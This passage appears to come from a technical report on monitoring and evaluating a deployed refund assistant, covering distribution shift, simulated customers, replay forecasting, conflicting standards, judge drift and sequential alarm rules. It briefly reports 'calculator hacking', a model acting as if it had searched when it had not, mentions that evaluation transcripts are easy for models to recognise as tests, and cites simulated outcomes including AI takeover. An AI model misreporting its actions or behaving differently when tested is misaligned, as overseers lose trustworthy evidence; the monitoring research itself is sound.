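Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of environments departs from the old one. For the change from 5 to 20 per cent it is about 0.14, so the bound is 0.2 + 26.4, or 26.6 per cent. The true figure is 0.48 per cent. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every pattern of failure, including one in which the assistant fails every customer in the growing group. It is of little use for rare violations, and it becomes infinite if the new environment contains a group that the old one lacked.

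### A change in the relation between input and outcome

The retailer can check overlap by looking at customers' messages, but it can't check r(x) that way. If the returns law changes but customers keep writing the same messages, every weight equals 1, so the reweighted estimate is the old violation rate, and only fresh labels can correct it. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, notes that labels are missing when a deployed model makes its predictions, which often makes it impossible to calculate the model's performance.

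In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured what it takes to recover from each kind of change. They studied *selective predictors*, which act only when a prediction seems reliable. An example is an assistant that decides clear refund cases and passes the rest to staff. A selective predictor's *precision* is the share of its decisions that are right, and its *coverage* is the share of cases it decides. Priye and colleagues certified a precision of at least 0.90 on one sample and then changed the conditions.

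The researchers tested a set of language models that sort users' requests by purpose. Some requests are out of scope, meaning they fit none of the available categories. In one group of experiments, the researchers raised the share of out-of-scope requests, which is a label shift. When that share reached 30 per cent, the unmodified system's precision fell to 0.753. In the other group, they left the requests unchanged and turned a fraction of the confident, correct answers into errors.

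| Change | Repair | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with the true shares | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with estimated shares | 0.867 | 0.687 |
| Outcomes changed, 5% severity | Fresh labels | 0.913 | 0.517 |
| Outcomes changed, 10% severity | Fresh labels | Nothing certified | 0 |

Reweighting with the true shares restored the precision, but the system then abstained on more than half of all requests. With estimated shares, which are all a retailer would normally have, precision stayed below the target. When the outcomes changed, weights based on the inputs did not help. Fresh labels helped up to a point, but at 10 per cent severity the system could no longer certify any decisions.

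Priye and colleagues also ran a monitor that labelled 5 per cent of traffic and tested two signals at 40 checkpoints. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a change in outcomes of 2.5 per cent severity only 11.3 per cent of the time. A monitor with more labels would do better. The exact figures won't carry over to refunds, because the researchers created all these changes artificially, using five models and one dataset. But shifts in the mix of requests are a real problem. Out-of-scope requests made up 6.25 per cent of the researchers' evaluation pool and 18.18 per cent of the same dataset's official test set.

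### Environments as the sampling unit

Reweighting treats a new environment as a new mixture of familiar cases. A fifth country may have its own returns law, payment systems and habits of complaint, which no weighting of German conversations can reproduce. The best evidence about that country may then be how much the first four differed from one another. This gives the retailer a sample of only four, even if it has a million conversations from each country.

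Suppose that the countries are *exchangeable*, meaning that the order in which the retailer entered them is uninformative about their violation rates. The new country is then as likely as any of the m countries already observed to have the highest rate. The chance that it is worse than all of them is therefore at most 1 in m + 1, and ties can only lower it. With four observed countries, the chance is at most 20 per cent. The retailer would need to observe 19 countries to reduce this limit to 5 per cent. More conversations per country would not reduce it, and the result doesn't limit how much worse the new country might be.

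*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) takes the same approach, treating each environment's risk as a draw from a distribution that it estimates from N environments. A retailer could apply the zero-failure bound to countries. If all four countries have violation rates within the 1 per cent limit, the retailer can be 95 per cent confident only that at most 53 per cent of such countries would exceed it. If all 23 of Klarna's markets were within the limit, the bound would fall to 12 per cent, and lowering it to 5 per cent would require 59 markets.

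Assuming exchangeability is also optimistic, because companies tend to launch first where they know the law and the language, so later countries are likely to be harder. Developers who build a medical model at one hospital face the same problem, and one model for predicting sepsis performed worse at a new hospital.

Countries may not be the right unit for judging whether evidence carries over. For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to carry out retail tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with an agent built on GPT-4o. Among participants aged 18 to 34, differences between countries were not statistically significant. But within the United States, the agent succeeded in 50.6 per cent of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with Black speakers of African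 American Vernacular English. Among those over 55, the same gap was nearly 19 points. A retailer that treated the United States as one environment would have recorded a success rate of 45.2 per cent and missed the difference.

### Partial pooling for small sites

Suppose the retailer runs a pilot in the fifth country and finds 3 violations in 100 conversations. The local rate is 3 per cent, with a Wilson interval from about 1.0 to 8.5 per cent, while the rate in the other countries averages 0.6 per cent. Using the local figure alone ignores what the retailer has learned about the assistant elsewhere, but if it pooled the data from all the countries, the pilot would barely affect the estimate.

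*Partial pooling* is a compromise between the two. In a simple version,

estimate = (n × local rate + k × overall rate) / (n + k)

where n is the number of local conversations and k is the number that the evidence from other countries is worth. If k is 500, the estimate for the pilot is (3 + 3)/600, or 1 per cent. If the retailer later finds 300 violations in 10,000 local conversations, the estimate rises to 2.9 per cent, because the local evidence now dominates. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which applies such models to the evaluation of language models, finds them more stable than either extreme, particularly when sample sizes are uneven.

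The right value of k depends on how much countries' true rates differ. A value of 500 would suit a standard deviation of about 0.35 percentage points, but four countries allow only a crude estimate of that spread. One way to decide whether to pool is cross-validation, which compares how well models predict data they were not fitted to. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared novices who had a language model with novices who had only the internet. The researchers fitted models that treated the five laboratory tasks independently and models that partly pooled them, and used cross-validation to choose a pooled one.

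Partial pooling reduces the average error across many sites by pulling unusual estimates towards the mean, so it can hide an unusually bad site, which is the one a regulator most needs to find. If the fifth country's true violation rate is 3 per cent, the pooled estimate of 1 per cent understates it by two thirds. The retailer should therefore publish the local count beside the pooled estimate, and label many more conversations if it finds three violations in the first hundred.

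Certifying every site separately avoids this but requires many labels. Priye and colleagues calculate that a system with a true error rate of 5 per cent needs 179 labelled decisions for an 80 per cent chance of being certified at 90 per cent precision. Certifying fifty groups at once takes 450 in each, or 22,500 in all. Merging groups reduces the number of labels needed, but the researchers warn against merging groups that have legal significance or matter for fairness. When they allowed only merges that kept the groups meaningful, coverage fell by 17 to 25 percentage points.

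### Simulated environments

A retailer can't open in 59 countries to learn whether opening in one more is safe, but it can simulate those countries. Kalai (2025), a safety researcher at OpenAI, takes this idea much further in the talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*. He proposes evaluating the process that trains a model, meaning the code that developers write, instead of the finished model. Evaluators would build many simulated worlds, each with its own synthetic training data and simulated people. In each world, they would run the training process, release the resulting model and continue the simulation. A program written in advance would then classify the outcome as a failure or not. Failures could range from unfair treatment to an AI system taking control.

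If a process never fails in a large sample of worlds, it probably won't fail in another world drawn from the same distribution. The zero-failure bound applies to worlds as it does to test conversations, but each success would require training a separate model. Kalai accepts that the method is expensive and needs much more work on efficiency, but evaluators could use it to observe long-term consequences that nobody could safely test in reality.

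The guarantee extends to the real world only if the real world could plausibly have been drawn from the distribution of simulated worlds. Kalai proposes simulating a broad range of worlds, since a single detailed simulation gives no guarantee if it is wrong. This seems sensible, but breadth alone can't justify the assumption, because the simulated worlds, like Duffey's scenarios, can't reveal a failure whose cause they all omit. Kalai said at the time that he had no paper on the proposal, which he based loosely on a 2021 paper.

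### Simulated customers and real ones

Companies already use a more modest kind of simulation, in which a language model plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how closely these simulated customers resemble people. They compared 31 simulators with 451 participants who worked through 165 τ-bench tasks with the same agent. On a 100-point index of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their details at the start, and changed course quietly when the agent made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that makes agents look more successful than they are with people.

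Seshadri and colleagues found that tests with simulated customers can either understate or overstate an agent's success with real ones. They chose 18 tasks in six equal groups, according to whether the agent had succeeded with simulated customers in none, one, two, three, four or all of five attempts. The overall simulated success rate was therefore 50 per cent by design, fairly close to the 45.2 per cent with Americans. But on the tasks where the simulated rate was zero, the agent succeeded with 30.8 per cent of real users, and where it was 60 per cent, the real figure was 39.0 per cent. Part of the first gap is a selection effect, since tasks chosen because the agent failed all five attempts will tend to have a higher success rate on new attempts. Selection is a less likely explanation for the second gap. On the full set of retail tasks, success rates also ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent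 depending on which model simulated the customer.

A simulator with the wrong absolute rates might still rank versions correctly, which is often what a developer needs. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested this at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, on four versions of an agent that handles card deliveries. For each version, they compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74. With only four versions, a random ordering would do at least this well one time in six.

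Nubank's experience is stronger evidence for using simulation to find faults before a live trial. In simulated conversations, a candidate replacement for the agent's model failed to check the status of information properly 35.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2.4 per cent for the existing model. Engineers reduced these failures by revising the prompt. In the live test that followed, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human rose by 8.8 percentage points, and satisfaction did not change significantly.

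### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) test a new model on real ChatGPT conversations. They take conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model labels the replies, and the share of bad ones is the forecast of the rate after release. This method keeps the realistic mix of requests that handwritten tests lack and gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. A detector classified at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and a similar share of the replayed ones.

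Williams and colleagues used a replay method to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, fixing the forecasts before they looked at the corresponding production data. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. On a logarithmic scale, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. Some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so any method that could tell the common kinds from the rare ones would score well on this measure. For GPT-5.4, the replay method had a smaller error in 11 of the 20 categories than simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but its average score was no better.

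The method was more useful when rates changed. It beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5. Across the releases, it correctly predicted the direction of such changes 84 per cent of the time.

The worst forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, they also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This made the mix of requests correct, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the test environment, such as tools that worked differently. Differences in the environment accounted for most of the largest errors. Without them, the biggest error from the changed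 mix of conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Researchers can even learn about much later models from old conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An outside researcher could therefore roughly identify which failures are common without access to a company's logs, at least for ordinary chat.

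### What calibration can show

Calibrating a simulator means comparing its results with live outcomes and correcting for the difference. The retailer could simulate its four existing countries, compare the simulated and observed violation rates, and report the gap. A small gap in all four would be good evidence that the simulator works for those countries, this kind of assistant and the violations the retailer's staff can recognise. But the two rates can agree and still be wrong if the same automated judge grades both sets of conversations, because it can make the same error in each. Williams and colleagues graded their forecasts and their production data by the same procedure, so their results are open to this objection.

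A correction measured in one environment may not fit another. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who calibrated the simulator on the first group would have underestimated its error for the second.

Changing what the system may do creates a similar problem. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) points out that when simulators learn from recorded behaviour, their predictions are unvalidated for actions that rarely appear in the recordings. The overlap condition therefore applies to actions too. If the assistant has never been able to refund more than 50 euros, the retailer's logs contain no evidence of how customers, or fraudsters, behave when it can refund 500. A simulator that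 closely matched every past month could still be wrong about the month after the limit changes.

It is just as hard to calibrate the simulator for rare failures. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably appear in neither a million simulated conversations nor a million live ones, so both measured rates would be zero. In the fifth country, the retailer can't compare the simulator with live outcomes until some customers have used the assistant. This is one reason to begin with a small trial in which staff can reverse every refund decision.

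## Whose standard decides whether an outcome was acceptable?

During a trial, staff who can reverse refund decisions still have to decide which ones were wrong. Suppose a customer wants to return an undamaged kettle 20 days after buying it, without its box. The law in her country gives her 14 days, the retailer's website promises 30, and the finance department has told staff to refuse anything without its original packaging. If the assistant refuses, it complies with the law and the finance department's instruction but breaks the promise on the website. A violation rate is therefore meaningless until someone chooses which standard to apply.

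Evaluators may disagree about whether an outcome was acceptable even when they use the same document as the standard. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), three language models checked the same 5,000 responses against the rules that OpenAI publishes for its models. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 per cent and o3 35.5 per cent. Although Gemini and o3 had similar rates, they disagreed on 23 per cent of the responses. The researchers wrote their questions to set one value against another, so these rates are not a guide to ordinary use.

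### Forms of value specification

A *legal rule*, such as a statutory returns period, binds the retailer whether or not it agrees, and a court can settle what the rule means. But a law may not specify what to measure. Mougan Navarro links three measures of fairness to political philosophies: equal opportunity to egalitarianism, equal outcome to socialism and equal treatment to liberalism. If one group of customers receives more faulty kettles than another, an assistant that decides every case correctly gives both groups an equal opportunity to get the refunds they deserve. But it fails a test of equal outcomes because it pays the first group more often.

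An *institutional utility function* assigns a weight to each kind of mistake. When Kong and colleagues tuned Netflix's automated judge, they gave a weight of 3 to catching bad explanations, 1 to passing good ones and 1 to rejecting bad ones for the right reason. They argued that nobody can withdraw a bad explanation once members have seen it, whereas the system can rewrite or drop one that it wrongly rejects. Explicit weights have the advantage of being easy to dispute. But they express the institution's preferences, and a retailer's customers might give a wrongful refusal far more weight than the retailer does.

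A *published behaviour specification* tells the public how a developer intends its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's version as a combination of background values and explicit rules, which it uses for training, evaluation and governance. Outsiders can test models against such a document. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) did this for 16 models in *SpecEval*, using documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They split each document into separate statements, used GPT-4.1 to write test prompts for each, and used language models to judge the answers.

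The main measure, *three-way consistency*, is the share of answers that comply with the developer's own document when the developer's own model is the judge. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. This is a sensible minimum test, since a model should at least pass when it is judging itself by its developer's rules. The scores are not directly comparable between companies, because each faced a different document and different prompts. Google's rules also dated from 2022 and came from an earlier system, Sparrow.

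A *rater guideline* turns any of these standards into instructions for judging a single case. At Netflix, writing experts supply pass and fail conditions with borderline examples, and raters must give a written reason for every failure. A judge may apply a guideline's wording literally. One statement in OpenAI's document required the assistant to respond to a dangerous situation with a disclaimer and generic advice, so models that explained how to perform CPR failed the test, even though CPR can save a life. Ahmed and colleagues blame the statement's wording for the low scores.

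Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that better wording of principles won't remove the need for judgement. He cites work by Buyl and colleagues on the comparisons that people and models label for training. In a large share of these comparisons, either two principles favour different answers or no principle favours either answer. The person or model labelling the comparison then chooses, and the label does not record how.

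Contradictions within a standard can also make it impossible to reach a violation rate of zero. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a request for information that is risky but has legitimate research uses. Answering may break a safety rule, and refusing breaks the instruction to assume good intentions. In 9.7 per cent of the scenarios where five OpenAI models gave the most divergent answers, a majority of the three judges flagged all five answers. The figure rose to 49.4 per cent if one judge's objection was enough to flag an answer.

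### Disagreement among human raters

Human raters also disagree, partly along national lines. *XDecideBench* (2026) compares one dataset's English labels with labels for the same items from 37 other locales, each with its own three raters. On a five-level toxicity scale, the English and local labels matched exactly in 45.7 per cent of cases and were at least two levels apart in 16.7 per cent. On a three-level scale for self-harm, they matched in 97.6 per cent. A single international standard therefore looks much more workable for self-harm than for toxicity.

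With three raters per locale, some of these differences must be due to chance, and others may come from translation. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) avoids both problems by using only English posts and comparing agreement between countries with agreement between randomly formed groups of raters. The differences between countries were too large to be random variation among individuals.

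In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that described both the demographics and the geographical background of their raters. In six of the eight, raters' cultural zone helped to predict their ratings even after the researchers accounted for demographics such as age and gender. But across all eight, adding cultural zone reduced the unexplained variation between raters by less than 5 per cent on average, and most of the disagreement was between individuals.

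A small average effect can still matter for particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four broad cultural groups and estimated that, for roughly 10 per cent of items, a majority in exactly one group would call the item unsafe. A panel without that group would have passed those items. The estimate falls to about 3 per cent under a stricter threshold for certainty, and it rests on as few as three ratings per group. Saakyan and colleagues also tested language models, which were a poor substitute for the missing raters. On *D3CODE* (2024), a dataset with 4,309 raters from 21 countries, the models did not consistently beat a rule that calls everything unsafe.

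Hiring local raters in each country would not produce one local standard either. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) examines the 50 responses on which native Arabic raters disagreed most about cultural appropriateness. Each had received both the lowest and the highest score on a five-point scale. The retailer should therefore keep each rater's label, because a majority verdict does not show whether the vote was three to nil or two to one.

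### Rescoring old outcomes

The retailer can apply a new standard to old outcomes without waiting for new customers. Suppose staff checked 2,000 conversations from March and found 12 violations, and the retailer then extended its returns period from 14 days to 30. Staff can recheck the same conversations under the new policy. They find that the assistant refused 18 customers who wrote between day 15 and day 30, and those refusals now count as violations. Three of the original 12 violations were payments to customers who also wrote between day 15 and day 30, and those now count as correct. The new count is 12 + 18 − 3 = 27, which raises the violation rate from 0.6 per cent to 1.35 per cent.

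Staff cannot reread the same 2,000 conversations, under any standard, to learn how the assistant performs in a new environment, such as one where requests are in Polish.

Staff can rescore outcomes only if the log contains the facts that the new standard depends on. Here they needed the dates of purchase and return, so a log containing only "refusal, correct" would have been useless. Nobody can foresee every future standard, but the records in this table would cover many of them.

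| What to log | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The full conversation and the action taken | Judging tone, honesty or any other quality that nobody has scored yet |
| Dates, price, country and condition of the goods | Applying a different law or returns policy |
| Versions of the assistant, its instructions and the policy in force | Separating the assistant's mistakes from changes in the rules |
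| Later disputes, complaints and corrections | Scoring the outcome as well as the output |
| Each rater's label, reason and guideline version | Recounting votes and finding disputed cases |
| How staff selected the conversation | Weighting the sample correctly |

Razeghi argues for recording reasons in particular. An explanation of why a rater put one principle above another lets outsiders review the decision, as a court's written opinion does. But such a log contains a great deal of private information, and a retailer that deletes conversations after a month can't rescore them in a year.

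Rescoring also applies the new standard to March's behaviour, which occurred under the old rules, so the rate of 1.35 per cent is not a forecast for April. If the retailer had told the assistant about the 30-day period, the assistant would probably have paid most of those 18 customers, and others who had stayed away would have written in.

### Results under several standards

Suppose the retailer has to choose between two assistants, A and B, and three parties each propose a standard for judging them. A lawyer counts refusals that the law forbids. A consumer body counts those and any other refusals that break the published policy. The finance department counts payments to customers who had no right to them. Each standard allows the errors it counts in at most 1 per cent of conversations.

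| Standard or rule | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.9% | 0.4% | B |
| Consumer body | 1.1% | 0.8% | B |
| Finance department | 1.1% | 2.0% | A |
| Worst result | 1.1% | 2.0% | A |
| Standards met | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | B |
| Average, equal weights | 1.03% | 1.07% | A |
| Average, finance 20%, others 40% each | 1.02% | 0.88% | B |

Reporting one result per standard, as in the first three rows, gives the most information but does not rank A and B. Using the worst result protects whichever party fares worst, but it lets anyone who proposes an extreme standard control the decision. Counting the standards met ignores how far each limit is missed. A misses two limits by a tenth of a percentage point, and B misses one by a whole point. Counting also gives extra weight to requirements that appear in more than one standard. Here the consumer body's standard includes every unlawful refusal,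 so the law in effect counts twice.

The weighted average resembles a proposal from moral philosophy for acting under *moral uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what is right, as opposed to uncertainty about the facts. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) describes the most influential version, William MacAskill's *maximising expected choiceworthiness*. An agent assigns each ethical theory a credence pᵢ, its degree of belief that the theory is correct, and each theory gives an action a score Cᵢ(a) for how choiceworthy the action is. The agent then picks the action with the highest value of

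Σ pᵢ · Cᵢ(a)

Duffey similarly averages over values by sampling them from a probability distribution. The argument for averaging is that a decision-maker has to act before philosophers agree. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) adds, following Bogosian, that when moral theories disagree widely, a judgement based on any single one is unlikely to be right.

One difficulty is *fanaticism*, in which a theory the agent barely believes determines the choice because it assigns enormous stakes. Suppose an agent has 99 per cent credence in a theory that favours one action by 5 points, and 1 per cent credence in a theory that favours another by 1,000. Weighted by credence, the differences are 4.95 and 10, so the agent follows the theory it considers almost certainly wrong. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* proposes replacing the average with methods that treat the theories like members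 of a society whose interests a decision-maker must combine.

### The political choice in the weights

A second objection applies even when no standard is extreme. A credence measures how likely a theory is to be true, but the finance department and the consumer body want to protect different people's money rather than offer rival theories about the same truth. Giving the finance department a weight of 20 per cent is therefore a political choice about how much its interests count, and calling the weight a probability hides this. In the example, this choice decides the result. If the other two standards share the remaining weight equally, B has the lower average when the finance department's weight is below about 31 per cent, and A does when it is above that.

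Averaging also requires the standards to use comparable scales. Suppose half of each assistant's conversations end in a payment, and the finance department reports wrongful payments as a share of payments instead of conversations. Its figures double, to 2.2 per cent for A and 4.0 per cent for B. With weights of 20, 40 and 40 per cent, the averages become 1.24 for A and 1.28 for B, so A now ranks ahead of B, although neither the assistants' behaviour nor the weights have changed.

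Separate reporting avoids both problems and keeps the choice visible to everyone, but the retailer still has to install one of the assistants. Neither is better by every standard, and both pass the legal standard, so it can't rule one out. A reasonable compromise is to choose the rule for combining the results before seeing the figures, publish the separate results, and state the weight at which the ranking would change. A reader who thinks the finance department deserves 40 per cent of the weight can then see that she would have chosen A.

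Someone must also choose which standards to include. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports a growing consensus that developers should not decide alone, and describes a method for drawing principles from the public. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people, found that they largely agreed with its document, and changed parts of it in response to the disagreements. OpenAI also released CoVal, a dataset in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked answers and wrote their own criteria for good ones. OpenAI says the dataset is not meant to describe a single correct answer. Consultation brings in standards a developer might have missed, but somebody still has to combine them.

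### Changes in the standard and the judge

A violation rate can change because the standard has changed. When OpenAI announced a revised specification, it reported that its models followed the document significantly better than its best system had the previous May. It attributed most of the improvement to better alignment but said some might come from changes to the policy.

Changes to a guideline are especially hard to detect when they affect the human raters and the automated judge together. Each week, Netflix compares its judge with its raters, and the judge must score no more than two standard deviations below the average rater. This check works well for detecting a judge that has drifted from the raters. But when reviewers keep finding a new kind of fault, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines, and the raters and the judge both follow the new version. The revision could then raise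 or lower the defect rate even if the raters and the judge still agreed perfectly.

Replacing the judge has less predictable effects. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which draws on 14,882 verdicts by language models, distinguishes three changes that can occur independently. The whole scale may shift up or down, the judge may reward different qualities, or it may lose the ability to tell cases apart. A newer judge was not reliably stricter or more lenient than its predecessor. A new instruction can also change the standard, even if the judge model stays the same. In one test case in *Who Drifted* (2026), the same model received a harsher prompt, which told it to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt.

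A fixed reference set can separate a change in the judge from a change in the system. Suppose the retailer sets aside a random sample of 10,000 conversations in March, and its judge flags 120 of them. By June it has a new judge, which flags 180 of 10,000 new conversations. The flagged rate has risen from 1.2 to 1.8 per cent. The retailer then runs the new judge on the March conversations, and it flags 170. The total change is

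1.8 − 1.2 = (1.7 − 1.2) + (1.8 − 1.7)

The March conversations have not changed, so the 0.5 points in the first bracket come from the judge. Only the remaining 0.1 points can come from the assistant or its customers, and chance alone could easily produce a difference that small.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* recommends this kind of comparison before a new judge scores anything important. If only the scale has moved, the retailer can adjust for it. If the new judge ranks the cases in a different order, no adjustment will restore the old results, and the retailer has to rescore the cases. If the new judge cannot distinguish good cases from bad, the retailer should not use it.

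The comparison shows that the judge has changed but not which version was right. To find out, staff need to relabel part of the reference set themselves periodically. If their labels stay the same while the judge's change, the judge's errors have changed. If their labels change too, the cause may be the guideline or the raters, and the retailer can find out which by asking some current raters to apply the old guideline. Because a random sample contains so few real violations, the retailer should add a separate group of known violations and borderline cases.

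A reference set also becomes outdated. If customers start to send photographs of receipts in May, the March conversations can't be used to test how the new judge handles them. The retailer can check this by running both judges on the June conversations, if the supplier still offers the old one. It should also add new cases to the set each quarter and report the results for the original cases separately. As with the labels used to correct a judge's verdicts, nobody should tune the judge on any of these cases.

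## How does a monitor tell a real change from chance?

Even if nobody changes the standard, the judge or the assistant, the observed violation rate will rise and fall by chance. Suppose the assistant has long broken a constraint in 0.1 per cent of its conversations, and the retailer's staff check 1,500 conversations a month. They will find an average of 1.5 violations a month, but in about one month in five they will find three or more, at least twice the usual rate. The retailer needs an alarm rule that is not triggered in most of these months but still detects a doubling of the true rate.

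### Repeated looks

An ordinary statistical test assumes that someone looks at the data once. At the 5 per cent level, it gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. If staff repeat the test every month on all the data collected so far, each look adds another chance of a false alarm. After ten equally spaced looks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 per cent for a standard two-sided test. It would be 40 per cent if every look used entirely new data (1 − 0.95¹⁰), but successive looks share most of their data. The chance continues to rise towards 100 per cent for as long as staff keep testing.

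Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this problem by generating 1,000 sequences of up to 1,000 observations and recalculating an ordinary lower confidence bound as the data arrived. The bound was supposed to be wrong at most 10 per cent of the time. It met this target when checked once, but under continuous monitoring the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at least once quickly passed 10 per cent.

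A simple remedy is to divide the permitted error among the looks. To allow for an unlimited number of looks, the retailer could give look *i* a share 6/(π²i²) of the 5 per cent, since these shares add up to one. The tenth look would then have to meet a level of 0.03 per cent. This method is valid but stricter than necessary, because it ignores how much data the looks share.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

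Manufacturers have long used *control charts*. They plot a measurement for each period and investigate any point beyond a limit, commonly three standard deviations from the average. This works well with plenty of data. If a service labels 10,000 outcomes a day and the violation rate is 0.1 per cent, the average is 10 violations a day, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. The limit is then crossed at 20 or more violations, which happens by chance about once in 290 days. If the violation rate doubles, the chance of crossing the limit each day is slightly more than half.

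The retailer labels 50 conversations a day and expects one violation every 20 days. A single violation would exceed the daily limit, so the chart would give a false alarm about that often. Plotting longer periods would help, but each point would still cover only its own period, so a modest rise lasting many months might never push a point past the limit.

The *cumulative-sum* rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence instead. Suppose the retailer wants to detect a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. A violation is twice as likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln 2, or 0.693, to a running score. An acceptable outcome is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln(0.998/0.999), or about −0.001. The score after each outcome is

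Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + sₙ)

where sₙ is the amount for that outcome. It takes about 690 acceptable outcomes to cancel one violation. At the baseline rate there are about 1,000 between violations, so the score keeps returning to zero. At the higher rate there are about 500, so it tends to rise until it reaches the alarm threshold.

Because the score can't fall below zero, a long good period doesn't delay the response to a later change. The disadvantage is that a false alarm will come eventually, and the user can control only the average time between false alarms. With a threshold of 4.6, a standard approximation puts that average at roughly 300,000 labelled outcomes, which is about a month at 10,000 labels a day and more than 16 years at 50 a day.

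### A bet against the baseline

A different rule can limit the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains such tests as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. For example, an auditor starts with one euro and bets that the violation rate is 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1. After each labelled outcome, her wealth is multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of that outcome at 0.2 per cent divided by its probability at 0.1 per cent. A violation doubles her wealth, and an acceptable outcome reduces it by about a tenth of a per cent (a factor of 0.998/0.999).

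If the rate is still 0.1 per cent, the average multiplier is

0.001 × 2 + 0.999 × (0.998/0.999) = 0.002 + 0.998 = 1

The bet is fair at the baseline, so the auditor can't expect to gain or lose, whatever numbers are chosen. If p(x) is the probability of outcome x at the baseline and q(x) is its probability under the alternative, the multiplier is the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x). Its average at the baseline is Σ p(x) · q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x), which equals 1 because probabilities add up to 1.

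Now suppose she stops betting as soon as her wealth reaches 100 euros. Stopping can't make a series of fair bets favourable, so at any later date her average wealth, over all the ways the outcomes could have turned out, is still one euro. In the cases where she has reached 100, she holds at least 100. In the others she holds at least nothing, because a multiplier is never negative. Therefore

1 ≥ 100 × P(wealth has reached 100)

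and the probability is at most 1 per cent. The argument works for every date, however distant, and for any threshold c, with a limit of 1/c. This is *Ville's inequality*, named after Jean Ville, who published it in 1939. The auditor can check her wealth after every conversation for years, and the chance that she will ever raise a false alarm remains at most 1 per cent.

### The time to detection

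If the rate has in fact risen to 0.2 per cent, the bet favours the auditor. Her wealth grows by multiplication, so the logarithm shows how fast. Its average increase per outcome is

0.002 × ln 2 + 0.998 × ln(0.998/0.999) = 0.000387

She needs to reach ln 100, or 4.605. Dividing 4.605 by 0.000387 gives about 11,900 labelled outcomes. About 24 of them would be violations, compared with 12 at the baseline rate. Collecting that many outcomes takes about 240 days at 50 labels a day. A full-time checker who judged one conversation a minute would need 25 days, and a service that labelled 10,000 a day would need just over one day.

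The exact average is somewhat higher because the last violation usually takes her wealth past 100, but it is at most about 13,700 outcomes. Individual cases vary widely, with a standard deviation of roughly 8,700 outcomes. For a retailer with 100,000 conversations a month, a 240-day delay means about 800 more violations than the old rate would have produced.

Larger changes take far less time to detect. The table shows the approximate average detection times if the auditor bets on 0.2 per cent whatever the true rate is.

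| True rate | Labelled outcomes | At 50 a day | At 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 116,000 | 6 years | 12 days |
| 0.2% | 11,900 | 240 days | 1.2 days |
| 0.5% | 1,900 | 37 days | 4.5 hours |
| 1% | 780 | 16 days | 2 hours |

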